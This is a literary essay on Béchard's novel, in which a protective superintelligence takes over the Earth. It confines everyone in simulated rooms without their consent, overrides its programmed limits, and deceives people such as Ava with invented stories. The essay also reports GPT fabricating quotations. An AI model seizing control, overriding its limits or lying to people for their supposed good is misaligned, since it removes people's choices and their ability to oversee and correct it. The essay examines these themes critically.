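# Deni Ellis Béchard's We Are Dreams in the Eternal Machine and life under a benevolent AI

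## The novel, its author and the world it imagines

*We Are Dreams in the Eternal Machine* (2025) is a speculative novel by the Canadian-American writer and journalist Deni Ellis Béchard. In it, an experimental AI known only as "the machine", whose one task is to protect humans and never harm them, takes control of the Earth and seals each of the seven billion people still alive in a softly lit blue room. They remain there permanently, each alone in simulated worlds that the AI shapes to their desires, and nobody dies for thousands of years.

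Milkweed Editions (2025) published the book in the United States and House of Anansi Press (2025) published it in Canada, both on 28 January 2025 and at 424 pages. Some listings give the year as 2024. Publishers Weekly's review of *We Are Dreams in the Eternal Machine* (2024) came out on 22 October of that year, but trade papers review books before they go on sale.

The machine is a superintelligence, which Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* defines as a system that "exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive domains". Alignment means making an AI's goals and behaviour match what people value or intend. Most stories about dangerous AI start from a failure of alignment. In *What If Instead of Making Paperclips We Asked an AI Super-Intelligence*, an essay for the website Literary Hub, Béchard says he wanted to write about the opposite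 case, "extreme adherence to alignment". For his characters, the result is paternalism, the overriding or bypassing of a person's choices for that person's own good. Parents do this to small children and seat-belt laws do it to drivers, but the machine does it to everyone, permanently and without asking.

### The author

Béchard, who is from British Columbia, told Shehrazade Zafar-Arif in the interview *Deni Ellis Béchard* for the literary magazine CRAFT that he grew up very poor and read whatever he could find. His novel *Vandal Love*, about a French-Canadian family whose children are all either giants or runts, won the 2007 Commonwealth Writers' Prize for best first book. His other books, described on his website, include a memoir of life with his father, who robbed banks, a novel about expatriates in wartime Kabul, and an account of a journey into the Congo to understand bonobos, apes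 that settle their conflicts through sex and share what they have. He has also reported from India, Cuba, Colombia, Iraq and Afghanistan. He told Zafar-Arif that journalism made him spend a lot of time listening to other people and asking himself why he was asserting a view, whereas "with fiction you can convince yourself that you're right".

Béchard came to technology through science writing. Scientific American lists him as its senior writer for technology, with two master's degrees in literature and a third, in biology, from Harvard. Several of his 2025 articles there cover subjects close to the novel's. One is about his conversations with the chatbot Claude 4 on whether it is conscious, and Scientific American's *Claude 4 Chatbot Raises Questions about AI Consciousness* introduces him as someone who thinks about AI both as a novelist and a reporter. Another, about OpenAI's video generator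 Sora, takes up an example from his Literary Hub essay, in which he imagines viewers ordering new seasons of *Game of Thrones* with Marilyn Monroe in the cast. The article's headline says AI could soon make exactly this happen.

In *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, Béchard argues that people judge AI against themselves, and that the intelligence that finally arrives "may be one we hardly recognize". The novel's machine is almost the opposite. It has vast powers, but Béchard told Zafar-Arif that it was a product of human thinking and that its purpose revolved around humans, and he thought this confined it.

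### Two Americas

The machine's takeover comes at the end of a long war. Alexander Sallas describes how the country breaks up in *Reality Bytes*, a review for the Literary Review of Canada. Americans elect Oswald "Oz" Stoll, a celebrity with swept-back blond hair who plays "ordinary Americans" off against "the elite". Stoll reaches economic agreements with Russia and China, drives out members of the military who don't support him, and suspends elections indefinitely. Then his own government attempts a military coup. Civilians from across the political spectrum take up arms, and large numbers of liberals leave for the west. Zoe McKenna, in *After the (second) American Civil War*, a review for the British Columbia Review, names gender roles and reproductive rights as key drivers of the conflict.

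The characters call this split Partition. Westerners call Stoll's authoritarian state in the east the Confederacy. In the opening chapter, each half calls itself the United States and treats the other as a rogue shadow of itself. Sallas uses "the other America" for the west, while Ava, a painter in San Francisco, uses it for the east.

Sixty years of civil war follow. Drones and automated weapons do most of the fighting, so the two populations hardly meet, and Ava knows virtually nothing about the people on the other side. From satellite images she knows a capital of stacked towers inside concentric walls, and around it forest that has grown back over the highways. (She later visits, but by then she is in one of the machine's simulations, so her trip is poor evidence of how the real east looked.)

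Life in the Confederacy is hard for most people and harder for women. Court Ludwick's review in Necessary Fiction describes a conservative society that has forcefully reasserted gender roles. Almost nobody gets to university unless they come from the "satellites", gated communities that the reader never enters. Tong Zhou adds in Harvard Review that the society is white-supremacist. Sallas reports that people call its upper class "mimics".

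Béchard told Zafar-Arif that many elements of the Confederacy are already present in American culture, and pointed to the alliance between techno-optimists and populists who want the 1950s back. He said that the people who support populist leaders are often not the ones who benefit, and that he wanted to see what would happen if they got the country they think they want. The east also matters to the novel's argument about AI, because it is a large part of the problem the machine sets out to solve. In the interview, Béchard asked whether the machine's solution is "objectively worse than going back into the past" and said he did not want readers to come away with an easy answer.

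### Six people, one family

The novel follows six people connected across the border. Ava paints solarpunk scenes, a style that imagines advanced technology in harmony with nature. She fled Virginia at thirty-six and is ninety-five when the machine takes over. Her husband, Michael, was a billionaire at thirty-two, with businesses in biotech, blockchain and the metaverse. He designed the original AI and has dementia by the time it takes over. Lux is the colleague who helped program the AI and whom Michael, in his dementia, once called the love of his life. Jae, their genetically engineered daughter, is a gifted student in the Confederacy who does not know the full story of her parentage. Her lover, Simon, turns to books in every crisis and survives by scavenging scrap metal and dealing drugs. Jonah, the son of Jae and Simon, is an infant when the machine takes over, and it raises him.

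Reviewers disagree about how many genetic parents Jae has. Zhou counts three (Ava, Michael and Lux), as does Michelle Anne Schingler in the Foreword Reviews notice of *We Are Dreams in the Eternal Machine*. Ludwick writes that Jae has four, but names only Michael and Ava. The opening chapter does not settle the matter. In it, Ava thinks of "the child", the worst of Michael's secrets, who was perhaps never born, but she does not say whose child it is. She also thinks of two people he left behind in the east, Lux and a close collaborator called Arthur. Three has more support, but "four parents" seems unlikely to be a slip, and Ludwick may have had a later chapter in mind.

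The characters' ages are also hard to reconcile. Michael and Ava flee almost sixty years before the machine takes over, but Publishers Weekly places Jae's pregnancy, which deprives her of an education, just before the takeover, when she is still young. If Jae is the child Michael left behind, either she was born decades after the embryo was made, or the novel's chronology is looser than the reviews suggest.

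### The form of the book

Béchard divides the novel into five parts: "Afterlife", "Creation", "Partition", "Eternity" and "Apocalypse". According to Zhou, the characters spend the first three parts reliving their pasts and gradually healing. The last two are about the future and what people would build once they have unlimited power and are no longer burdened by their pasts.

The order of the parts suggests that the story is not told chronologically. "Afterlife" comes first, and Ava's opening chapter begins at the moment of the takeover, though she doesn't know it. She collapses at her easel, finds herself in a blue room without doors or windows, and then wakes in what looks like a hospital, where a doctor tells her she has had a stroke. The reader later learns in pieces, through her memories, about the war that drove her west.

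Other characters' memories fill in the rest, and they overlap. McKenna notes that the reader often revisits the same place, moment or conversation, sometimes through one person's memories and sometimes through several people's. This suits the premise, since the machine lets people go back into their own memories and some of them do little else. It also makes the book hard to navigate, and even the number of protagonists is unclear. McKenna counts four, Zhou five and Schingler six.

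### From a magazine feature to a novel

In 2019 Béchard was senior writer at Stanford Magazine, the university's alumni magazine, and was working on a feature about AI and ethics. After more than thirty interviews, he decided the subject was too big. "That could be a 300-page book," he said (*Good Things Happen in Twos*, Stanford Magazine, 2019). So he narrowed the feature to the news media.

The result, *Deceit Gets Smarter. Can Truth Keep Up?* (2019), covers the surveillance of journalists in China, deepfakes, and software that helps reporters search millions of leaked documents. Parts of it seem to anticipate the novel. Béchard writes that AI "can transform cultures without revealing that it is guiding billions of human lives". He also writes that for Chinese journalists, real prisons are being replaced by "virtual prisons", which are harder to see and so harder to report on. A Stanford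 scholar tells him that many Chinese citizens accept social credit, a system that scores people's behaviour and grants privileges accordingly, because they hope it will improve the country.

While preparing the feature, he also read *Superintelligence* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He stopped at its story of an AI that turns the universe into paperclips and began to wonder what an AI would do if its task were to protect people.

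Then the COVID-19 lockdown came to the Bay Area, and even the parks closed. Restless, Béchard ordered a virtual reality headset, and from his living room he swam with sharks and walked on planets without atmospheres. His situation seems much like the blue room, in that he was shut indoors because other people had become dangerous to him, and the headset let him go anywhere.

The Miramichi Reader's *We Are Dreams In The Eternal Machine by Deni Ellis Béchard* (2025) reports that the novel started as a short story. Béchard had no plan for a book. He told Zafar-Arif that the first draft was a thought experiment of thirty to forty pages and did not yet have all of the present characters. After that the book "went in all directions", and he repeatedly put it aside and threw a great deal away.

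Béchard was often tempted to give up, and he says he kept going because he was persistent and a little obsessive. The book stayed in fragments for a very long time while he worked on the characters' stories separately. He wrote Jae and Simon first, setting their story in a landscape much like the rural Northern Virginia where he had spent many years, and treated it almost as a novel within the novel. He then wrote Jonah, followed by Ava and Michael, and returned to Jonah, who lives between the two worlds and so was an obvious way to join them. Finally, he rewrote the narratives to connect them more closely.

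The experts Béchard interviewed for the magazine had told him not to expect any real advance in AI soon. He had written most of the novel when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and he felt that he had to engage with the new technology somehow, according to 105.9 The Region's *Deni Ellis Béchard on writing an AI-focused novel at the dawn of ChatGPT* (2025), a Canadian Press story by Nicole Thompson. He had a low opinion of AI's writing style ("trained on too much bad prose"), but he used GPT to check facts already in the story and to find quotations from real authors to use throughout the book. He discovered that it might make up a quotation when it could not find one.

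"GPT has a tendency to tell us what we want to hear," Béchard told Thompson. He took GPT's invented quotation as confirmation of one of his themes, that an AI will put obedience ahead of truth. An invented quotation is weak evidence of how a superintelligence would behave, but the behavior closely resembles that of the machine in his novel, which also gives people what they ask for, whether or not the thing exists.

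## How a rule against harm leads the machine to separate everyone

The machine starts with a single task, which Milkweed Editions quotes as "to never harm humans and to protect them", and eventually puts each of seven billion people in a separate sealed room. Béchard has explained the steps that lead there several times, and he treats them as nearly inevitable. Most of them follow, but one is weaker than he suggests.

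### From the rule to the rooms

Béchard starts from Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure people and also forbids it to let them come to harm "through inaction". Asimov set out all three laws in "Runaround" in March 1942, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*, though the First Law had appeared alone in "Liar!" the year before. The clause about inaction matters most here, because under it a robot that watches a man drown breaks the law just as one that pushes him in does. Asimov's Second Law requires robots to obey people unless this conflicts with the First, so a robot could refuse an order to let someone walk into danger.

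The machine has the same two duties, never to harm anyone and to protect everyone, and the trolley problem shows how they can conflict. The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the problem in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson expanded on it in 1976. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone at a switch can divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. A human could defend either choice as the lesser evil, but the machine can't, because diverting the trolley would harm one person and doing nothing would fail to protect five.

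In his Literary Hub essay, Béchard points out that the designers of self-driving cars already face choices in which someone will be harmed, such as whether a car should hit one pedestrian or swerve into a crowd. An AI that ran the world's shipping and built its skyscrapers would face such choices all the time. Sooner or later it would have to choose whom to sacrifice, unless it could "remove the entire system in which any human can be harmed".

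That system consists largely of other people. Béchard told Thompson that you can't put humans together and expect nobody ever to get hurt. So a machine with enough power would separate them, and it would have to keep them apart forever, because two people who met again after a thousand years could still hurt each other.

This argument depends mostly on the word "never". A machine that only had to reduce harm could settle for better hospitals, safer cars and an end to the war, and would stop when a little more safety meant giving up too much of something else. Under "never" it has no stopping point, because even one murder a century is too many.

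### The paperclip maximizer

Béchard meant all this as a reply to Nick Bostrom. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal. It isn't hostile to people, but its goal takes no account of them.

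Béchard agrees with the warning but thinks a different scenario is far more likely. People have little reason to ask a superintelligence to make paperclips but good reason to ask one to protect them. And if a machine built to make paperclips could use the whole universe as raw material, one built to protect people could just as well rearrange human existence to keep them safe.

Béchard told Zafar-Arif that he had found the paperclip example in Bostrom's "2003 book, *Superintelligence*". The book came out in 2014, but as Envisioning's *paperclip maximizer* explains, Bostrom introduced the idea in a 2003 paper and expanded on it in the book. The mistake matters because the 2003 paper also outlines Béchard's scenario. Right after the paperclip example, Bostrom describes a subtler failure, in which a superintelligence brings about something that people might now think desirable but that turns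 out to be "a false utopia", with "things essential to human flourishing" lost for good.

Bostrom treated the two cases as versions of the same mistake, and he seems to be right. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* describes a case between them, in which an AI with the goal of increasing the number of smiles, as a stand-in for happiness, might rearrange everyone's face. In each case the AI pursues one thing with enormous power and doesn't protect anything its designers left out of the goal. The cases differ in what happens to people, since the paperclip maximizer doesn't need them and Béchard's machine can't let any of them be lost.

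Bostrom also suggests that a superintelligence could help people work out the "real intention" behind a request, so that clumsy wording would do less damage. The novel's machine could surely work out that its makers did not intend the blue rooms. But knowing this gives it no reason to stop, because its task is to protect people, not to do what its makers meant.

### What counts as harm

The weak step in Béchard's argument is the claim that separation complies with the rule. If terror and bereavement are harms, the machine harms almost everyone alive by separating them. In the opening chapter, Ava feels "wave after wave of claustrophobic terror and physical pain" in the blue room. McKenna describes people rising in terror when they find that the partner or child they usually wake beside is gone.

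The machine must therefore have a narrow idea of harm, something like death and lasting injury. But separation seems unnecessary to prevent those, because a machine that can seal up all of humanity in a moment could presumably also catch a fist or stop a bullet, and leave people in their homes. It couldn't prevent the harm that people do by leaving, lying and falling in love with someone else (Michael and Lux, for example) that way. To justify separation on those grounds, it would need a wider idea of harm, which would count separation itself among the worst harms.

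The best defence of the machine is that somebody would suffer whatever it did, even if it did nothing. Béchard told Zafar-Arif that he was imagining an AI in "a global situation where human harm is inevitable", and by the time of the takeover the civil war had lasted sixty years. The machine chose the course that hurt everyone once and, it believed, never again. This defence is reasonable, but it means that the machine has not escaped the trolley problem, because it still chose to harm people in order to prevent other harm.

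The machine must protect humans whether or not they want protection. Béchard writes that when he described his scenario to a friend, the friend asked, "Where do I sign up?" A rule that required consent would allow the machine to separate only volunteers like him. But people who preferred a dangerous life among others would remain in danger, so the machine must separate them too.

Jack Williamson told a similar story in his 1947 novelette "With Folded Hands". According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Robots* entry, its robots take their Prime Directive, "to serve man, to obey, and to guard men from harm", so literally that they set out to make everyone safe and happy, by permanent tranquillization or lobotomy if necessary. Stoddard argues in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"* that Williamson was looking at Asimov's benevolent robots from a different angle rather than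 returning to the older hostile ones. Béchard's machine starts from nearly the same rule as Williamson's robots but is gentler, because it changes the world around a person before it changes the person.

### Aligned, misaligned or out of control

Béchard has described the result in two ways that sound contradictory. In the essay he calls it "extreme adherence to alignment", but in the interview he says, "That's the misalignment that would occur." His publisher says the machine "overrides its programming", and Ludwick goes further, writing that it "goes rogue".

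"Extreme adherence" is a good account of how the machine reaches this outcome. It never turns against the value that people gave it or secretly wants something else, as the AI in a more conventional story would. "Misalignment" is the more accurate word for the outcome itself, because people valued many things besides safety, but safety was all they got.

"Overrides its programming" is consistent with both if the programming included limits as well as the rule the machine follows. McKenna writes that the machine overrode its programming in order to deliver on its primary goal. On this reading, its makers gave it a goal and some limits on how to pursue it, and it broke the limits to achieve the goal. Béchard similarly writes, in his summary of the paperclip maximizer, that it might override its limitations to do what it was designed to do. "Goes rogue" is the least helpful of these phrases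 because it suggests that the machine stopped doing its job.

### How the machine looks after people

The blue room is comfortably warm and faintly lit by its walls. People who were ill or failing when the machine took over regain the bodies and minds of their prime, and they do not age or die after that. This follows directly from the rule against harm, because old age also kills people.

The machine then gives each person worlds to live in, which they can touch as well as see. Ludwick calls these worlds indistinguishable from reality. People can relive memories, go home to copies of those they loved, or invent new places. The copies can be very exact. Jae lies in a replica of her old house and garden and wonders whether it contains "maybe even the original molecules of the only life she knew".

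These worlds are based on the machine's theory of why people are unhappy, which Zhou quotes. People want reality to match their desires. It doesn't, so they lie to themselves until it seems to. But their desires keep changing, the old lie no longer fits, and they are "forever lost". The machine therefore makes each world mirror the mind of the person inside it, which it says "stabilizes their desires by making them available in a way that is satisfying".

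The word "stabilizes" is worrying here. The machine could close the gap between what people want and what they have by changing what they have, which a simulation can do without limit. It could also change what people want, or at least keep their desires fixed. Its statement covers both. If the machine is steadying people's desires as well as meeting them, then it has partly produced their satisfaction and can't cite it as proof that it has served them well.

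Zhou lists violence, along with knowledge, sex and creation, among the desires the machine meets. The machine took over the Earth to prevent violence, but it can allow violence in the simulation because each person is alone there and can burn down a city without hurting anybody.

Company is harder to supply, because most people want others around them and real company would bring back the danger. The machine therefore offers shared worlds, in which a person seems to meet other real people. According to Zhou, they meet only reflections of those people and remain alone in their own world. A lonely person there is still alone, and the machine has only hidden this from them. One character, who had thought of the shared worlds as "the last space for authenticity", comes to see the people there as "their more beautiful reflections, their perfected echoes".

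Ludwick reports that the machine colonizes other planets and absorbs entire ecosystems. Schingler describes its domain as an ever-expanding Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure built around a star to capture most of its energy. Seven billion private universes that never end presumably need that much power. The rule covers only humans, so the machine can treat forests and whatever lives on other planets as material. This makes it a lot like the paperclip maximizer, which also starts with the Earth and moves on into space.

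In their reviews, Ludwick writes that the machine never truly attains consciousness, and Zhou calls it "not a sentient machine but a probabilistic system, like a giant LLM". An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and it generates text by predicting what is likely to come next. The comparison fits a machine that gives people back their own desires. If the reviewers are right, the machine feels neither malice nor affection and is benevolent only in what it does.

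### From safety to happiness

The machine's rule does not mention happiness, but Publishers Weekly gives the machine's mandate as "ensuring human happiness", and Zhou, who quotes the rule correctly, also says that the machine's purpose is to make people happy. Béchard's own essay shifts from protection to happiness too. It begins with an AI that protects people, and by the middle the AI is "acting in the interest of our happiness". He suggests that an AI trained on centuries of human writing would notice that we are "a role-playing species", willing to live inside fictions that make us feel safe, free and powerful.

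The machine talks this way too, so the reviewers have not simply misread the book. In a passage that Schingler quotes, someone asks it who people will be if they stop caring about what is real. It replies, "You will be happier," which doesn't answer the question of who they will be.

There is a natural route from the first aim to the second. Someone alone in an empty room forever will be miserable and may try to hurt themselves. If misery is a kind of harm, then protecting people means keeping them content, and contentment requires worlds, company and the fulfilment of desires. But this is the wide idea of harm, which the machine could not have held when it took people from their families. It seems to count suffering when deciding how to furnish the rooms and to ignore it when deciding whether to build them. (Williamson's robots slide in the same way. The sign in their shop window promises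 to guard men from harm, but in the text in Astounding Science Fiction (1947) one of them tells a rival dealer that they exist "to increase the happiness and safety of mankind".)

### Ava and the missing painting

The opening chapter shows the machine's care from Ava's point of view, before she knows that the machine is responsible for it. Ava, who is ninety-five, hears a voice in the blue room telling her that the Earth is gone, or that she has left it; she isn't sure which. She feels terror and pain, then wakes in a hospital overlooking San Francisco Bay, where a young doctor called Abdou Levi tells her that she has had a stroke.

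If Ava remembers the voice correctly, the machine first told her something like the truth and turned to the stroke story only after she panicked. The story explains the blue room as a hallucination and gives her a reason to be in bed for a month. Dr. Levi then tells her that she is lucid enough to accept or refuse an experimental treatment, and she asks, "What do I have to lose?" The machine is asking her permission to give her imaginary pills, though it did not ask whether she wanted to leave the Earth.

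The pills look like amethysts and later like emeralds, and they make her young. Her hair grows in black, her skin regains its copper colour, and she notices she isn't wearing her glasses. Michael happens to have begun the same treatment a week after her, and his dementia lifts. Years pass. Spiralling towers rise along the coast, streets become hanging gardens, and the government gives her a penthouse because she is an artist. The news stops mentioning the war and eventually reports that it is over.

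Ava becomes suspicious because nothing goes wrong. She reasons that if this is the last dream of a dying brain, it will have a limit, and its fantasies will eventually repeat. So she tests Michael by picking fights, asking about Lux and the child, and telling him about her affairs with other artists. He responds to all of it with love and patience. He is also more handsome than he used to be, and resembles the kind of man she often wished she had married.

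None of these oddities settles the matter, because each has another explanation. Curing his dementia might have changed his personality, he meditates a lot, and everyone else is kinder now too. The artists she meets count against her theory, because they are so unlike anyone she could have imagined that she thinks they must be real. The machine's improvements all support one another, which makes any deception hard to detect.

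She needs something she can check against her own memory. Almost sixty years earlier, before they fled Virginia, she and Michael hid her best canvases in a vault beneath their country house. They fly east and find the house an empty shell, with even the light sockets stripped from the underground rooms. Behind a hidden door at the back of a closet, the canvases are still in their rack, and Michael says that nothing has changed.

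But a good deal has changed. The paintings are in the wrong order, with her favourite no longer in the last and safest place, and the smallest is missing. So is the electronic equipment that Michael kept there, including records of his virtual worlds, which the real Michael would hardly have forgotten. And someone has pencilled hundreds of lines of verse on the backs. Ava half recognizes them but can't name the poem. It is Shelley's "Ozymandias", about the broken statue of a king who had boasted that his works would last. (The Confederacy's founder goes by "Oz", which may or may not be a coincidence.)

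Ava wonders how a mind so much greater than her own could make such a mistake. The chapter does not explain this, but the machine may not have been wrong about the room. If Simon, the book-loving scavenger, or someone like him had once found the real vault, the machine may have copied it accurately. In that case, the copy's accuracy revealed that the world was false, and the machine's only error was the remark it had Michael make.

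Michael asks Ava whether she was looking specifically for this canvas, and she lies and says yes. He now seems to her "just a helper", watching to see how he should respond. The years of patience came from this helper. According to Publishers Weekly, the real Michael has woken in a separate alternate reality, so Ava hasn't reconciled with him, and he doesn't know that she forgave him.

This is unusually pure paternalism, because the machine gains nothing from its lies about the stroke, the treatment, the husband and the peace. Each lie spares Ava some pain, but together they keep her for years from making any real decision about her situation. She can choose her lovers and her apartment, but she can't object to her confinement, because she doesn't know about it.

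The deception ends when she is ready. She tells herself that she wants the truth and says she needs some air. "It's okay," Michael says, in a voice that isn't quite his. Through the doorway she sees blue sky where there couldn't be any, and it spreads along the walls towards her like water until she is back in the room, alone.

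## What freedom is left to the people inside

In the blue room, Ava can have almost any life she likes, as long as she lives it alone. Whether this makes her free depends on what she wants to do. The machine hardly limits what she can choose within her own world, but she can't refuse the arrangement or leave it. She also can't help or harm other real people, because she never meets any. The novel doesn't distinguish between these kinds of freedom, but the distinction helps explain why six people in much the same situation respond to it so differently.

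The machine doesn't let people leave, and it evidently doesn't let them kill themselves either, since nobody dies for thousands of years. Anyone who did get out might find very little of the Earth left, because the machine has absorbed whole ecosystems.

In his Literary Hub essay, Béchard writes that everyone in such a world would see themselves "as both god and prisoner". He sees this as the end of a long process of individuation, in which people have increasingly shaped their surroundings to suit themselves. He thinks the remaining question is what it means to have so much power with no other humans around.

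### What each of them gains and loses

Ava does best of the people inside the machine. Béchard told Zafar-Arif that Ava and Michael each experience it through whatever gave their lives meaning before, and for Ava this was art. Ludwick writes that Ava despairs over her imprisonment but is elated that her work can now extend beyond the canvas. She used to paint worlds in which people and technology had merged, and now she can build those worlds and walk around in them. According to Schingler, the machine also gives her centuries to develop a new kind of art. Béchard called her way of living there more "sustainable" and said that if the machine took him, he would probably live most like her.

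Ava's work no longer has a human audience, though. When she made her early paintings, a few friends told her unkindly that a seller of technological fantasies was paying for her art, but they had looked at the paintings and disagreed with her. In his essay, Béchard asks what happens when art is no longer "a line of communication between two human minds". Ava can fill a world with admirers, but she would have as much reason to doubt their admiration as she had to doubt Michael's patience.

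Michael needs other people more than Ava does, though his reasons aren't very flattering. Béchard said that Michael's satisfaction came from taking society apart and reshaping it, and from a sense of the future. Michael can still design any society he wants, but its citizens would be the machine's copies and nothing he did would lead to anything. In a passage Ludwick quotes, Michael calls the machine a "solar-system-sized hamster wheel" and decides that an "evil human-hunting AI would have been better than this", because it would have driven humans to evolve. He is "ready to see it burn".

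It is hard to sympathize entirely with Michael, because burning the machine would presumably kill many of the seven billion people inside it. He already changed all of their lives without asking them when he designed the original AI, and the power over other people that he misses so badly includes the power to make such decisions for them.

Jonah has never known any other life, but Zhou writes that he gradually begins to question his perfect reality. According to Milkweed Editions, as he learns about the violent past, he comes to want revenge on the leader of the regime that hurt his family. The machine caters to violent desires, so Jonah can presumably kill this man as often as he likes, but he would be killing a copy. If the real man was alive at the takeover, he now has a blue room where he is young and safe and gets whatever he wants, because the machine's rule protects everyone. The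 machine spared Jonah from living under the Confederacy, but it also removed any chance of holding someone accountable for it.

Jae and Simon spend much of their time in the place the machine took them from, absorbed in concerns that no longer matter inside the machine. Jae is again an ambitious young woman in a society that has no use for ambitious young women, and she tries to find out who her parents were. Simon relives poverty, religious oppression and a life of crime. Zafar-Arif notes that he can also escape into fantasy lands, but Ludwick writes that he struggles to leave the old violence behind despite the machine's endless possibilities.

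The machine can give them some of what they want. Jae can see the life she lost when she became pregnant, in what Schingler calls "tragic visions of flourishing at last", and she would really know anything she learned from a simulated teacher. Simon wants reconciliation, which is harder. He can try version after version of it, but a Jae the machine made to satisfy him can't really forgive him, because she can't really refuse. Schingler describes the characters as "seeking forgiveness when there's no one left to ask". The real Jae is still alive in another room, but he can't reach her.

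The Miramichi Reader quotes a character who has realized, in "this prolonged solitude", that a conversation involves more than two people, because each brings an inherited language and culture. A copy could probably supply the language and culture very well, but the other person would still be missing.

Milkweed Editions describes Lux's dream that science will free humans of their limitations and they will be "reborn as divine machines". Lux gets part of this, since people in the blue rooms no longer age and can remake their surroundings at will, which gives them some of the powers of gods. But they are still human, with the same grudges and griefs, and they depend completely on a machine they don't control. The machine's rule may even make Lux's dream impossible, since an AI that must protect humans has some reason to stop them from turning into something else.

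### The case for the machine

Simon's memories are also the best argument for the machine. Béchard told Zafar-Arif that much of what happens to Jae and Simon in the real world happens to people all the time today. He gave these events so much space because he wanted readers to feel "what problem the machine is trying to solve". In the old world people survived by learning to "be harmless but essential", a line from the novel that both Schingler and The Miramichi Reader quote. Jae had little say over her future there, and other people mostly made it worse. The machine gives her a world she controls and removes everyone who could hurt her.

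Michael owes the machine his mind, even though he hates it, and Ava, who resented dying, owes it her life. If the machine had left them alone, neither would have had much freedom for much longer.

Béchard takes seriously the friend who asked, "Where do I sign up?" He writes that for many people, the dystopia to fear is the world they already live in. Billions of people need treatment for diseases of overconsumption, while billions more are malnourished. Loneliness and deaths of despair are lowering life expectancy, and the rich show off their pleasures online for everyone else to envy. Many people would volunteer to live under an AI that promised to satisfy every longing.

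He also told Zafar-Arif that dystopian novels irritate him, because he often thinks their authors wrote them "with a moral in mind", and that he didn't want to write "a book saying AI is good or bad". Much of the reading in a bioethics course he took warned that society might end up like Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, which bothered him because he remembered the novel as more ambiguous. So he read all of Huxley's work and concluded that Huxley's perfect future lay somewhere between *Brave New World* and reality. He said that his own characters, including Simon, Ava and to some extent Jae, also have many positive moments inside the machine.

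The novel is more interesting because it doesn't give a verdict, but the comparison behind that choice, between the machine and a return to the past, is too favorable to the machine because the Confederacy is easy to improve on. The machine could have opened its universities instead, and Jae could have studied at one with other people.

### Nozick's experience machine

The American philosopher Robert Nozick posed a simpler version of the problem in *The Experience Machine* (1974). He imagines a device that can give people any experience they want. They float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, and they believe that they are writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick asks whether anyone should plug in for life. If all that matters is how life feels from the inside, they should, but he expects most people to refuse.

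Nozick gives three reasons. People want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is an "indeterminate blob" who isn't brave, kind or witty. Finally, the device confines them to a world no deeper than what people can construct. He then imagines other devices that would fix these failings, including a "result machine" that produces in the real world whatever results a person would have produced. He finds these disturbing too, because they live people's lives for them.

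Some of these objections don't apply to Béchard's characters. Nozick's users forget that they have plugged in, but Ava and the others discover where they are and then have to decide what to do there. Ava really does compose her pictures, even in a simulation, and Michael is clearly not an indeterminate blob. But the characters have lost other things, most of which depend on danger or on other people. Simon can't apologize to Jae, Michael can't reform a country, and it is hard to be brave when nothing can hurt you or kind when you are alone.

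Nozick's worry about a man-made world applies even more strongly to the novel, because each of the machine's worlds mirrors the mind of a single person. In 1989, he added that one distressing thing about the device was that "you are alone in your particular illusion". He thought a shared illusion might be less objectionable, but that people want to share something real. He also argued that people care about the direction of their lives, and would give up some happiness for a life that gets better instead of worse. This fits Michael, whose life has no prospect of improving, although he has everything else he could want.

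Nozick's people decide whether to plug into his machine, and in the 1989 version friendly aliens offer everyone the same choice. Nobody chose to enter the novel's machine, so even a person who would gladly have accepted has a complaint. Nozick also sets aside "extremely dire alternatives", such as a life of torture, so his argument can't show that Jae should prefer the Confederacy.

### Would people plug in?

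Most philosophers side with Nozick. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 77% of 1,642 philosophers said they wouldn't enter the experience machine or leaned that way, and 13% said they would or leaned towards it. But people may refuse because they dislike change, not because they value reality.

Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, tested this in 2010 by asking students whether they would leave the machine rather than whether they would enter it. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to your door, tells you that your whole life has been a computer program, and asks whether you'd like to unplug. De Brigard gave different versions to groups of 24 students. When real life meant a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay in the machine. When it meant life as a millionaire artist in Monaco,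 half chose to stay. When he gave no details about real life, 54% chose to return to it.

If people valued reality as much as Nozick supposed, far more of them would have chosen to unplug. De Brigard concluded that people prefer whatever life they are used to, a tendency known as status quo bias. The groups were very small, though, and the last two results differ by a single student. The prison result is also easy to misread. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 13% chose reality but does not mention the prison.

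Jonah is in much the same position as De Brigard's subjects, since he grew up in a simulation and has to decide what he thinks of it. Status quo bias would lead him to prefer the machine, but he doesn't. His preference isn't evidence about real people, but about half of De Brigard's students would have agreed with him.

Dan Weijers tried to remove the bias in either direction in a 2014 study, which Rowland describes in detail in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017). Weijers first asked 79 people Nozick's original question, and only 16% said they would plug in. He asked another 82 about a stranger named Boris, who has spent half his life in an experience machine without knowing it and had nearly all his best experiences there. Of these, 54.5% said Boris should choose the machine. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), a set of conference slides, Weijers attributes only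 about 12 percentage points of the increase to removing status quo bias, about another 12 to choosing for a stranger, and about 16 to cutting irrelevant details.

Rowland objected that life in the machine was also much happier for Boris, so people might value reality and still think the extra happiness outweighed it. He ran a version in which both lives were equally happy, and 73 of 81 people chose the real one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the study badly flawed because nobody could answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. A better objection is that Boris lost no happiness by living in reality in this version, so anyone who thought reality might matter even slightly had a reason to choose it. The result suggests most people give reality some value, but it doesn't show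 how much.

Weijers's 2018 surveys come closest to the novel. He asked 140 American online workers to imagine that it was 2062 and someone had offered them a permanent place in an experience machine. Each machine held only one person, who would meet "enhanced versions" of their favourite people but nobody real. 42% said they should accept. He asked another 101 workers to imagine that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and would be out of contact forever, whether or not the worker accepted. In this group, 68% said they should accept.

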